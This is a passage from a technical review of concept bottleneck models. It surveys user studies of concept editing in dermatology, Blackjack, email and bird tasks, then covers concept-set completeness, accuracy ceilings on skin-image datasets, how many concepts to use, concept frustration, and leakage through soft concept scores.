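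Despite its name, this is not a strict concept bottleneck model, because the final classifier also receives the network's general image features. Ali and colleagues added these features because they were concerned that eight noisy attributes would not carry enough information. They warn that, with the features included, the attributes do not fully explain the model's decisions. Editing is also less effective, because the image features may still carry evidence of spikes after a radiologist sets "spiculation" to zero. Radiologists supplied the ratings for training, but Ali and colleagues do not list a test of clinicians' corrections among their contributions.

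The evidence for all three systems comes from stored images. None of the three papers reports a prospective trial, which would follow new patients and compare doctors' decisions with and without the model. Marcinkevičs and colleagues plan to test their model on patients from another country and want to move beyond retrospective data. Ali and colleagues say that strong results on their original dataset are not evidence of clinical readiness. Other kinds of AI for cancer imaging have been tested prospectively. Borra and colleagues cite studies in which AI matched and sometimes exceeded radiologists at reading mammograms and classifying lung nodules. They also note that American and European regulators emphasise transparency and human oversight. A concept layer might help a developer meet those expectations, but the developer would still have to show that the concept values are accurate and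 that doctors make better decisions with them.

### Dermatologists and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Participants saw the model's prediction and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could move a slider for each concept to update the prediction. Half the participants also saw saliency maps. The model was 88% accurate on its full test set but only 70% accurate on the ten photographs in the study.

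Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 edits on 32 of the 120 cases. About half the edits looked like corrections, in which the participant moved a concept once, to a value near 0 or 1. The rest looked like tests of how the model would respond. Only 14 edits changed the model's predicted diagnosis.

Participants who made edits were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Every participant had the model's prediction, the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show which of these, if any, improved accuracy. The participants did better than the model, which was 70% accurate, but they were experts and might have done equally well without it. The study didn't measure how accurate they were on their own.

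The edits often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. This fits the oracle results on SkinCon, the same collection of photographs, where correcting concepts increased the average error of some models. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors gave weight to different findings. If so, a doctor can correct the finding she considers decisive without changing the model's diagnosis.

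Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they edited concepts and 82% of the cases where they did not. Because 66% is closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped people trust the model to the right degree. A simpler explanation is that people edited concepts when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing 70% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time also does not prove good judgement, because a person could do so while accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones.

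In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts described the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and its label was the best move. Half had a model that was 99% accurate on its test data, and the rest had one that was 81% accurate because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. Within each half, some people saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and others could also edit the concepts, with or without saliency maps.

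People chose the best move more often when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the suggestion. The rates were 91.0% and 84.6% with the more accurate model, and 81.4% and 78.1% with the less accurate one. The combined difference was statistically significant, but only on a one-sided test, which requires weaker evidence than a two-sided test.

The results for editing were less clear. Among people who could edit the less accurate model's concepts but had no saliency maps, those who edited were 84.3% accurate and those who did not were 75.7% accurate. With the more accurate model, those who edited were less accurate than those who did not, at 83.8% and 86.6%. Across all the groups, editing had no significant effect on accuracy, but it increased agreement with the model from 77% of moves to 87%. Furby and colleagues read this as a sign that editing can make people trust a model too much.

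Players' ratings of the explanations were not clear evidence that seeing and editing concepts helped. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, players who had seen no concepts rated the more accurate model's explanations at 0.74, the same as some groups that could see and edit concepts.

### Sorting emails and identifying sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments designed to separate the effect of editing from the effect of having any AI support. The paper criticises the Blackjack study for having only 13 people in each group and for asking them to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider.

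The 705 participants, recruited online, each did one of two tasks. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request", which are partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each model had only six concepts because longer lists are harder to follow.

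The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support. Everyone judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. As is often the case in practice, participants didn't find out whether their answers were correct.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Birds: accuracy | Birds: accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
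| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With the emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. The concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Editing had no measurable benefit. People were 82% accurate on emails where they had edited a concept and 83% on the others.

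With the birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no support, but the group that saw only the label did not. The difference between the label alone (79%) and editable concepts (83%) was not significant either.

A clearer advantage appeared only after the researchers excluded people who never edited a concept, about a third of those who could. The remaining participants were 86% accurate, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label. But this comparison was no longer between randomly assigned groups. The people who chose to edit may have been more motivated or better at spotting details on a bird, while the label-only group still included everyone.

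Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. This is some evidence against general motivation as the explanation, since motivation should help with both tasks. It doesn't rule out that the people who chose to edit were already good at recognizing birds. The safest estimate of the benefit of offering editable concepts is therefore the four-point difference between the full groups, which could be due to chance. Compared with fixed concepts, the difference was one point.

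### What users correct and whom they trust

Participants in these experiments left most of the model's concept errors in place. In the bird task, people who could edit changed 33% of the concept values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. These averages include people who never edited anything. The results show that users usually edit to correct errors, but that testing a model with an oracle, which fixes every error it is asked about, greatly overstates how much a typical user will correct.

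The support also did not protect people well from the model's wrong predictions. People with editable concepts were 60% accurate on the two birds that the model misidentified. The overall results imply that accuracy on these birds was roughly 70% for people with no support, 55% for people with only the label, and 50% for people with fixed concepts. These three figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that people followed the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling experiment in which participants often agreed with the model whether or not it was correct.

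Editing made people slightly more confident in their bird identifications than they were with no support. It did not significantly change their overall trust in the model in either task. However, people who actually edited were less likely than those shown only the label to agree that the system could do the task better than a novice. This may be a benefit, since the model was wrong about a fifth of the items and people who edited had more opportunity to notice its mistakes.

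Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most useful when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to judge, and users are willing to interact with the model. The third condition is hard to separate from self-selection, because users chose whether to interact. The unfamiliar task was also the one with clear-cut concepts, so the experiments cannot show which of the first two conditions mattered. The researchers also picked bird photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. The task would have been harder with the standard bird dataset, where labels can describe parts that aren't visible in the photograph.

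### Seeing concepts in a self-driving car

Much of the benefit in these studies came from seeing concepts, whether or not people could edit them. A driving study also supports this. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a system from MIT and the autonomous vehicle company Motional that explains a car's behavior with phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". In tests on a private track, these explanations helped safety drivers predict more accurately what the car would do. A larger simulation with non-experts gave similar results.

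CW-Net is better understood as a concept-based explanation of a black box than as a true concept bottleneck. Its developers added concepts to a motion planner that was already trained, and these concepts describe the planner's decisions without altering how it drives. In a strict bottleneck, the planner would have to choose its path from the concept values alone. The reported benefit also came from reading the concepts, not from editing them.

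The study shows that concepts can help a person anticipate a machine's mistakes in time to act, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Concepts can also help engineers find faults. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), an earlier version of the research, reports that CW-Net failed to detect its concept for bicycles. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, which would be worth knowing before anyone relied on the car near them.

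### When the person is unsure

A doctor who suspects a bone spur but isn't certain can't express that uncertainty in an interface that accepts only yes or no. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can enter a probability instead.

In the made-up knee model, this works well. If the radiologist is 60% sure of the spur, she enters 0.6, and the grade becomes 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.44 = 2.24. This equals the average of the two possible grades, 2.64 with the spur and 1.64 without it, weighted by their probabilities. The two results match because f is a weighted sum. If f is more complicated and has learned only from 0s and 1s, its training doesn't determine how it should treat 0.6. A developer could run f once for each combination of possible answers and average the results, but the number of runs doubles with every uncertain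 concept, so ten uncertain concepts would require 1,024 runs.

Collins and colleagues tested standard bottleneck models and a variant that represents each concept by a vector. They used chest x-rays, with 13 findings as concepts, and images of handwritten digits, which the models had to add up. A single setting varied the simulated answers from fully certain to random. When the models had learned only from definite labels, even a little uncertainty in the answers made corrections much less effective. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a vague answer contains less information than a definite one. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the loss, even when the uncertainty in training did not match the user's, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

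Real people also need a way to express their uncertainty. The annotators of the bird photographs could mark each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". For a model to use these answers, a developer has to decide what probability "probably" stands for. If an annotator says a wing is "probably" brown, the developer must also decide how to divide the remaining probability among the other colours. Collins and colleagues found that these choices affect the model's accuracy. They therefore collected new annotations, called CUB-S, in which people gave probabilities for the individual options.

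Allowing uncertainty would also help with hidden body parts, because annotators could record a probability instead of a 0 when they don't know. For appendicitis, Marcinkevičs and colleagues similarly suggest adding categories between the presence and absence of a finding.

### Deciding when to ask an expert

A person's stated uncertainty is easier to handle than a confident mistake. An expert who is right 80% of the time should overrule a concept predictor that is right 55% of the time, but not one that is right 97% of the time. This is why the simulated expert's later corrections in the robot experiment undid part of the gain from the first ones.

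One remedy is to train the system to choose between using its own prediction and deferring to a person, an approach called learning to defer. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies this to concept bottlenecks and experts who are sometimes wrong. Its experiments include one expert for the concepts and another for the label, so the system can defer on a single concept or on the final decision. By contrast, ranking concepts by how useful a correct answer would be assumes that the expert will answer correctly.

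To work well, a deferral rule needs a good estimate of the expert's accuracy on each concept, not just an average over all of them. The language model in the same experiment was usually right, but not about knees, where the concept predictor most needed help. A rule based on the language model's average accuracy would have sent it the questions it was worst at. To avoid this in a hospital, developers would need records of how often doctors are right about each finding, checked against something more reliable than another doctor's opinion.

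## When a concept set is enough to determine the label

Even a perfect expert can correct only the concepts on the list. On the SkinCon photographs, Shin and colleagues' models still got about 29% of cases wrong after an oracle had corrected every concept. One likely reason is that two lesions can match on every listed concept and still have different diagnoses. Such matches limit accuracy, and a developer can calculate that limit from the labelled data before training any model.

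### Measuring what the concepts leave out

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A label with two equally likely values has one bit of uncertainty, and a label that is already certain has none. If a proportion p of lesions is malignant, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from case to case. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(Y;X), is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C), is how much knowing X further reduces that uncertainty, on average, once C is known.

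A concept set is complete when the label Y and the input X are conditionally independent given the concepts C, or I(Y;X|C) = 0. Once the concept values are known, the image gives no further information about the label. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out that most concept bottleneck models implicitly rely on this assumption.

Suppose 200 skin lesions have only two concept profiles, where a profile is a full list of concept values.

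| Profile | Benign | Malignant | Best answer | Correct answers | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | Benign | 80 | 0.72 bits |
| B | 10 | 90 | Malignant | 90 | 0.47 bits |

A model whose only input is the profile has to give every lesion with profile A the same answer, and likewise for profile B, so it can be right on at most 170 of the 200 lesions, or 85%. A more accurate g or a more flexible f cannot raise this limit.

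Of the 200 lesions, 110 are malignant, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.99 bits without the concept profile. Knowing the profile reduces this to an average of 0.60 bits, so the concepts provide about 0.40 bits of information. If the image fully determines the diagnosis, then I(Y;X|C) is 0.60 bits, which is the information lost by using the concepts in place of the image.

An image doesn't always contain enough information to determine the diagnosis, and when it doesn't, the concept vocabulary accounts for only part of the 0.60 bits. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists correctly diagnosed 66.2% of the images that a group of neural networks had all classified correctly, but only 29.6% of those that the networks consistently got wrong. The dermatologists' errors suggest, but don't prove, that the second group of images lacked the necessary information.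 If so, a developer could waste time searching for a missing concept that no photograph shows.

Concept sets can rank differently by bits lost than by accuracy. Suppose another list puts 60 of the same 200 lesions, all benign, in profile A, and the other 30 benign lesions and all 110 malignant ones in profile B. The accuracy ceiling is still 85%, but the loss falls to 0.52 bits. A doctor would probably prefer this list, because every lesion in profile A is benign.

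A complete list is useful only if people can judge its concepts from the input without already knowing the label. A list whose only concept is "malignant" is complete for predicting malignancy, but it explains nothing. The definition of completeness also doesn't require the concepts to be visible in the image.

### Completeness relative to a trained model

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a related measure for explaining a network that is already trained. Their concepts are directions in the network's internal numbers, and the score compares two accuracies:

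completeness score = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

To find the accuracy from concepts, researchers train a small network to turn the concept scores back into the original network's internal activations, then feed the result through the original network's remaining layers. If a black box were 95% accurate on the 200 lesions and guessing were 50% accurate, the two profiles could score at most 0.35 ÷ 0.45, or 0.78.

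The score is relative to a particular black-box network, so it can be high even when the concepts are far from complete. If the network were only 85% accurate, the same profiles could score 1 and still lose 0.60 bits. Yeh and colleagues note that their measure can also apply to a dataset without a model, which brings it closer to the accuracy ceiling.

For a single yes-or-no concept, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the main term of the score can be computed without extra training. Each predicted label is coded as −1 or 1, and the labels are averaged within each concept value. The best accuracy is one half plus half the weighted mean of the absolute values of these averages. With the true diagnoses in place of predictions, the averages are −0.6 for profile A and 0.8 for profile B, so the best accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% again.

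*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts when the score is low, but testing candidates one at a time can miss concepts that matter only in combination. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each of m concepts is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the label is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. The full set of m concepts determines the label and scores 1, but leaving out even one concept makes predictions no better than guessing and reduces the score to 0.

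### Accuracy ceilings on skin images

In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) calculated the ceiling for Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 magnified images of skin lesions. The concepts are the seven criteria of a standard melanoma checklist, such as pigment pattern, streaks and blood vessel shape. The label is whether the lesion is a melanoma.

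The images have 305 different profiles. For 255 of these profiles, covering 705 images, all images with the same profile have the same diagnosis. The other 50 profiles (16.4%), covering 306 images, each include both melanomas and other lesions. A model that gives the more common diagnosis for each of these 50 profiles is right on 226 of the 306 images. The highest accuracy possible from the profiles alone is therefore (705 + 226) ÷ 1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "not melanoma" would be 75.1% accurate.

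The conflicts are concentrated in the cases that matter most. Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54%) share a profile with at least one other kind of lesion. Irregular dots and globules, one of the checklist's warning signs, appear in 79% of the images with conflicting profiles and 29% of the rest.

The 92.1% figure is probably too high a forecast for new patients. The 1,011 images are spread over 305 profiles, so many profiles have very few images, and a profile with only one image cannot show a conflict. A larger collection would probably reveal more conflicts.

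The figure may be too strict in another respect, because some conflicts come from annotation mistakes. For example, a melanoma and a harmless seborrheic keratosis share a profile because both are annotated as having hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other criteria. When Nápoles and colleagues looked at the images, the melanoma appeared to have irregular pigmentation and vessels, while the keratosis appeared to have regular pigmentation. If dermatologists confirmed this, correcting the annotations would separate the two lesions without adding a concept.

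Nápoles and colleagues argue that most conflicts reflect real ambiguity, because the less common diagnosis makes up 31% of a conflicting profile on average, more than they would expect from stray errors. This is weak evidence when profiles are small. The five most evenly split profiles they list contain two to four images each, and a single annotation error can evenly split a profile of two.

The ceiling applies to hard bottlenecks. A soft bottleneck can exceed it if its scores carry additional information, a form of leakage. Nápoles and colleagues conclude that any concept bottleneck model that scores above 92.1% on the unfiltered dataset must be using such information. This follows for the full set of 1,011 images, but they acknowledge that a smaller test set can have a higher ceiling by chance.

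They also made a version of the dataset without the 306 conflicting images, which raises the accuracy ceiling to 100%. The best of the 19 hard bottleneck models they trained on it was 90% accurate, with 70% concept accuracy. About 84% of the remaining images are not melanomas, so 90% is a modest improvement on always answering "not melanoma". The filtering removes more than half of the melanomas, including those hardest to tell apart from harmless lesions by the checklist, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a clinic.

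The accuracy ceiling depends on the label as well as the concepts. *DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) analysed the 3,230 SkinCon photographs, which dermatologists had annotated with 48 concepts, and found only 813 different concept profiles.

| Label to predict | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|
| 113 diseases | 38.9% |
| 9 categories of disease | 77.6% |
| 3 broad groups (benign, malignant, non-neoplastic) | 82.2% |

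The 48 concepts are therefore far from enough to name the disease, but they do better at placing it in a category. Even the 77.6% is less impressive than it looks, because 65.1% of the photographs belong to one category, inflammatory conditions. These ceilings are also optimistic, because Huang and colleagues calculated them on the same photographs that supplied the profiles. On held-out photographs, the best model they tested named the correct disease in 19.0% of cases, even though it received the dermatologists' concept labels.

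### Removing concepts from the bird data

The bird dataset allows a more controlled test, because researchers can start from a complete set and remove concepts. With the standard majority-vote labels, each species has its own profile of 112 attributes, so the attributes determine the species. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottleneck models with different numbers of attributes and found that missing attributes reduced accuracy most in models that restrict leakage, such as independently trained ones.

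In the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 attributes by choosing seven of the 28 attribute groups at random. With these, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. The independent model of Koh and colleagues identified 76% with all 112 attributes, but it also had a larger image network, so the missing attributes may not explain the whole difference. When Espinosa Zarlenga gave f another 500 unnamed values along with the 22 attributes, accuracy rose to 73.3%, so the photographs evidently contained useful information that the 22 attributes did not capture.

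A concept list can allow more profiles than there are classes and still be too short to determine the label. Distinguishing 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. Seven attribute groups with three equally common options each would supply 11.1 bits if the groups were independent. In real birds, back colour often goes with wing colour, so the second attribute adds less information than the first.

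This redundancy helps when g mispredicts a concept. If two species differ on ten attributes, g can get one wrong and f may still identify the bird. If concepts are removed until the two species differ on only one, a mistake on that attribute is enough to confuse them. Removing concepts can therefore reduce accuracy even when every species still has a unique profile.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because labelling many concepts for every example is expensive and developers rarely know in advance which ones a task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga also infers that automatically generated concept lists are incomplete, because models that use them are usually still less accurate than black boxes. This inference is less secure, since errors in predicting the concepts also reduce accuracy. A calculation that uses the true concept values, as on Derm7pt,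 avoids this problem.

### How a vocabulary falls short

A concept set may lack a concept that the label depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. Similarly, the appendicitis model's labels depended partly on the width of the appendix, which was not on its list. Gaps are hard to foresee when a list is applied to new patients. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) notes that a dataset from clinics in South India closely followed an earlier concept list but added concepts such as stretch marks and nail abnormalities.

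In other cases, the right concept is on the list but is too coarse. For 11.1% of the SkinCon photographs, the only concepts marked are "plaque" (a raised, flat-topped patch) and "erythema" (redness). Many diseases fit that description, and a doctor would need finer distinctions to separate them. *SkinCon* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives another example. A scar is evidence that a lesion is benign, but skin cancer can also return near the scar left by an earlier removal. A single yes-or-no value for "scar" doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a model may count the scar as reassuring when it should be a warning. Splitting the concept in two would help if the photograph or the patient's history shows which kind of scar it is.

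Some useful cues have no name. People can recognise a face without being able to list what makes it distinctive. Kumar and colleagues' 2009 face-verification system made fewer errors when it used resemblance to reference faces as well as describable traits. It is hard to measure how much such cues contribute, because annotators cannot label what they cannot describe. Other cues have names but depend on more than one image. Dermatologists look for an "ugly duckling", a mole unlike the patient's other moles, and a list of one mole's properties cannot include that comparison.

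Disagreement between annotators can make a good concept set look incomplete. Suppose a single concept determines the diagnosis exactly, but annotators record it wrongly for 15% of benign lesions and 15% of malignant ones. The recorded concept then has an accuracy ceiling of 85%, the same as in the earlier example, although no concept is missing. A developer can't tell from the ceiling alone whether to add a concept or improve the annotations. Having several experts annotate the same sample of images would help distinguish missing concepts from annotation errors.

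On Derm7pt, some disagreement between experts is inherent in the concepts. Globules (small round spots of pigment) range gradually from regular to irregular, and experts draw the line in different places. Combining several opinions can hide such disagreement. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024), for example, rescales radiologists' scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. If two radiologists score a feature 0 (absent) and two score it 1 (present), the average is 0.5, the same as if all four had agreed that it was moderate.

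The bird data have the opposite problem, in that their concept labels contain more information than the photographs. The standard labels give every bird the attributes of its species, even the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden, so the 112 attributes in effect encode the species. This makes the set complete by construction, so we can learn little from its completeness about what an observer could work out from a photograph.

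### Tasks defined by their concepts

A concept set is most likely to be complete when its concepts are part of the label's definition. A Sudoku board is valid if every row, column and block is correct, so those 27 concepts fully determine the label. Knee grading comes close, because radiologists use bone spurs and joint space narrowing to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues call such tasks "normatively defined" and expect concept bottleneck models to suit them.

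The earlier knee results support this. When Margeloiu and colleagues gave f the true findings, its error was small, so the ten findings were nearly enough to determine the grade. The remaining error could come from findings that the list omits, from f, or from differences between the radiologists who read the findings and those who assigned the grades.

By contrast, the criteria in the seven-point checklist are evidence of melanoma but do not define it. Doctors use the checklist to judge which lesions look suspicious, then confirm melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope, so two lesions with the same profile need not have the same diagnosis. Bird species are similar, since a heron with unusual feathers is still a heron.

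The distinction also affects what the model's success means. A bottleneck that grades knees from the standard findings reproduces a human convention, and its mistakes are departures from that convention. The melanoma checklist is also a convention, but it can be wrong about the patient, so a model could apply it perfectly and still miss a cancer.

For tasks that concepts do not define, Koh and colleagues suggest asking people to find the missing concepts. They cite a 2015 system that asked online workers how the examples in selected pairs differed. The workers' answers became concepts for recognising the artist of a painting, detecting deceptive reviews and identifying popular jokes. The same approach could start from a conflicting profile, by showing dermatologists a melanoma and a harmless lesion with identical concept values and asking what differs. The answer might be a new concept or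 an annotation error in one of the images.

### How many concepts to use

A longer list is more likely to be complete, but it also gives f more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), analysed this trade-off in a simplified setting. The input is a list of d numbers from a vision-language model, and the label is a weighted sum of them. Each of the k concepts is a direction in the same space, so its value is also a weighted sum of those numbers.

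They compare a linear model that uses only the concept values with one that uses all d numbers, each trained on n examples. Let ε be the squared size of the part of the true rule that no combination of the concepts can express. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the expected squared error is:

error with concepts = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × error without concepts + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε

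The first term is smaller for shorter lists. With 512 input numbers, 100 training examples and ε = 0, a model with 50 concepts has 82% of the error of the model without concepts, and one with 200 concepts has 88%. The second term is the penalty for an incomplete list, and it grows with the amount of data. The factor multiplying ε is 0.35 with 100 examples, 0.83 with 300 and 1 with 512. With 512 examples, the model without concepts can learn the rule perfectly because the setting has no noise, and the concept model's error is ε.

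This extends the linear analysis by Koh and colleagues, which assumed that the inputs affect the label only through the concepts. In both analyses, a bottleneck can help when data are scarce. The new formula also shows how an incomplete concept set becomes a greater handicap as the dataset grows.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used the language model GPT-4 to propose concepts and CLIP to score them. Lists of fewer than 100 concepts worked better with few training examples, and lists of more than 200 worked better with many.

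A designer can therefore compare the number of concepts with the number of training examples before collecting more labels. The value of ε is harder to know in advance because it depends on the true rule, which the model is supposed to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose building the list one concept at a time. A language model suggests a concept, and the designer keeps it only if its values vary enough across the data and it reduces the error on held-out examples. The process stops when the estimated ε falls below a chosen threshold.

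When the type of f is not yet settled, they suggest measuring how much a new concept changes the predicted distribution of the label. The average of this change over the data is the mutual information between the label and the new concept, given the concepts already on the list. In the example with 200 lesions, a new concept present only in the 20 malignant lesions of profile A would add 0.36 bits and raise the ceiling from 85% to 95%.

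Adding concepts one at a time still fails on the odd-or-even example of Yeh and colleagues. No concept in that example reduces the error until all the others are on the list, so the procedure would reject every one. A designer who suspects such a combination needs to test the concepts together. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also accept that for some tasks no list of human concepts will reach the threshold, for instance when people know little about the relevant features. In those cases, they suggest combining the concepts with other information from the input, which a later section covers.

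### Checking for misleading and noisy concepts

A second result from the same paper concerns confounders, features that happen to accompany the label in the training data. If most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, a model may learn to recognise the surroundings. In the linear setting, the resulting bias is proportional to the overlap between the concept's direction and the confounders' directions.

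A designer can check this before training by comparing the text embedding of each concept with those of suspected confounders such as "indoor" and "outdoor". Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar did so for a task with cats and dogs, after removing concepts about the surroundings by hand. The concept model was more accurate than a model using the full CLIP embedding, and the difference grew as the training photographs became less balanced. In 12 further tests, where the animals or vehicles appeared in unfamiliar contexts, the concept model's accuracy was typically more than ten percentage points higher. But the check works only for confounders the designer thinks of, and only if the embedding represents them accurately.

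Noisy concept values cause a different distortion. In the simplest case, noise in one concept shrinks its estimated weight:

estimated weight = true weight × variance of the concept ÷ (variance of the concept + variance of the noise)

Suppose narrowing has a true weight of 1.6, and the noise in its recorded values has a quarter of the variance of its true values. The estimated weight is then 1.6 ÷ 1.25, or 1.28. The noise can also distort the weights of other concepts. If spurs often accompany narrowing, for example, f may give spurs some of the weight that belongs to narrowing. A designer can estimate the noise by having several people annotate the same images, and then decide whether to include a hard-to-judge concept.

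### Contradictions that point to a missing concept

A missing concept may also change how the known concepts relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But on a round Earth, a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both poles. The two distances seem to contradict each other until the person adds a third concept, depth.

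To look for such contradictions, the researchers train a concept bottleneck model, a black box and a sparse autoencoder on the same embeddings. They then compare three directions: two for known concepts and one for a feature the autoencoder found. Each pair gets a similarity between −1 and 1, with more weight on directions that strongly affect the black box's prediction in doubtful cases. The three directions are "frustrated" if the similarity between the two known concepts has a different sign from the product of their similarities to the feature.

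In the Earth example, the two distances have a negative similarity to each other. Each also has a negative similarity to depth, so the product of those two similarities is positive, and its sign disagrees with that of the similarity between the distances. If the similarities to depth were −0.6 and −0.5, the contradiction would have a strength of 0.30. A pair's score is the strength of its worst contradiction over all the autoencoder's features. In 50 simulations, the average score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. A version that ignored the effect on the prediction did not distinguish between them.

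Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow, assuming normally distributed concepts and a yes-or-no label that depends on a weighted sum of them plus noise:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/U)

U is the variance in this sum that the known concepts cannot predict, including the noise. S is the variance that they can predict, and it has three parts. The first is the variance of the known concepts' own contribution. The second is the variance of what they predict, through correlation, about the unknown concepts' contribution. The third is twice the covariance between these two contributions, which is positive if they reinforce each other and negative if they oppose.

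Suppose U is 1 and the known concepts contribute 4 on their own. If the unknown concepts are unrelated to the known ones, S is 4 and the best accuracy is 85.2%. Now suppose the two sets are correlated, so that the known concepts reveal 0.25 of the unknown contribution, with an overlap of either +1 or −1. If the contributions reinforce each other, S is 4 + 0.25 + 2 = 6.25 and the best accuracy is 87.9%. If they oppose each other, S is 4 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.25 and the best accuracy is 81.3%. So a missing concept can lower the best accuracy more when it is related to the known concepts than when it is unrelated.

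Simulations on 600 artificial datasets were consistent with this. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate under frustration, and their concept predictions were worse too. The black box was about equally accurate whether the unknown concepts reinforced or opposed the known ones, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

The evidence from real data is weaker. In one test, a model used positive and negative sentiment to detect sarcastic headlines, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity. In another, the model used white upperparts and a gull-like shape to distinguish gulls from terns, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two in both tests, but the results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488). The researchers also chose the missing concepts themselves, so the tests do not show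 that a designer could use a high score to find a concept nobody had thought of.

A designer can use the score to check a concept list for signs of a missing concept before deploying a model, but only after training all three models. The score is also poorly suited to finding a missing concept that is unrelated to the known ones, because such a concept increases U and lowers accuracy without creating any contradiction between the known concepts. Counting the profiles that have conflicting labels can reveal this kind of gap, and it requires only a table of concepts and labels.

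## Leakage: when concept values carry more than the concept

A soft bottleneck can exceed the accuracy ceiling set by conflicting profiles because it passes probabilities or scores to f instead of a plain yes or no. Values of 0.90 and 0.95 both mean "present", but if g usually gives 0.90 to benign lesions and 0.95 to malignant ones, f can learn to tell the two apart. When a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself that f can use, researchers call it leakage.

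The 200 skin lesions from the previous section show how far this can go. Suppose the list has a single concept, "irregular border", and g returns these values:

| Border | Diagnosis | Lesions | Value from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Malignant | 90 | 0.95 |
| Irregular | Benign | 10 | 0.90 |
| Regular | Malignant | 20 | 0.10 |
| Regular | Benign | 80 | 0.05 |

Someone who knows only whether the border is irregular can diagnose at most 170 of the 200 lesions correctly. But if f is a small neural network, it can map each of the four values to the right diagnosis. Task accuracy is then 100%, and so is concept accuracy, because every value is on the correct side of 0.5.

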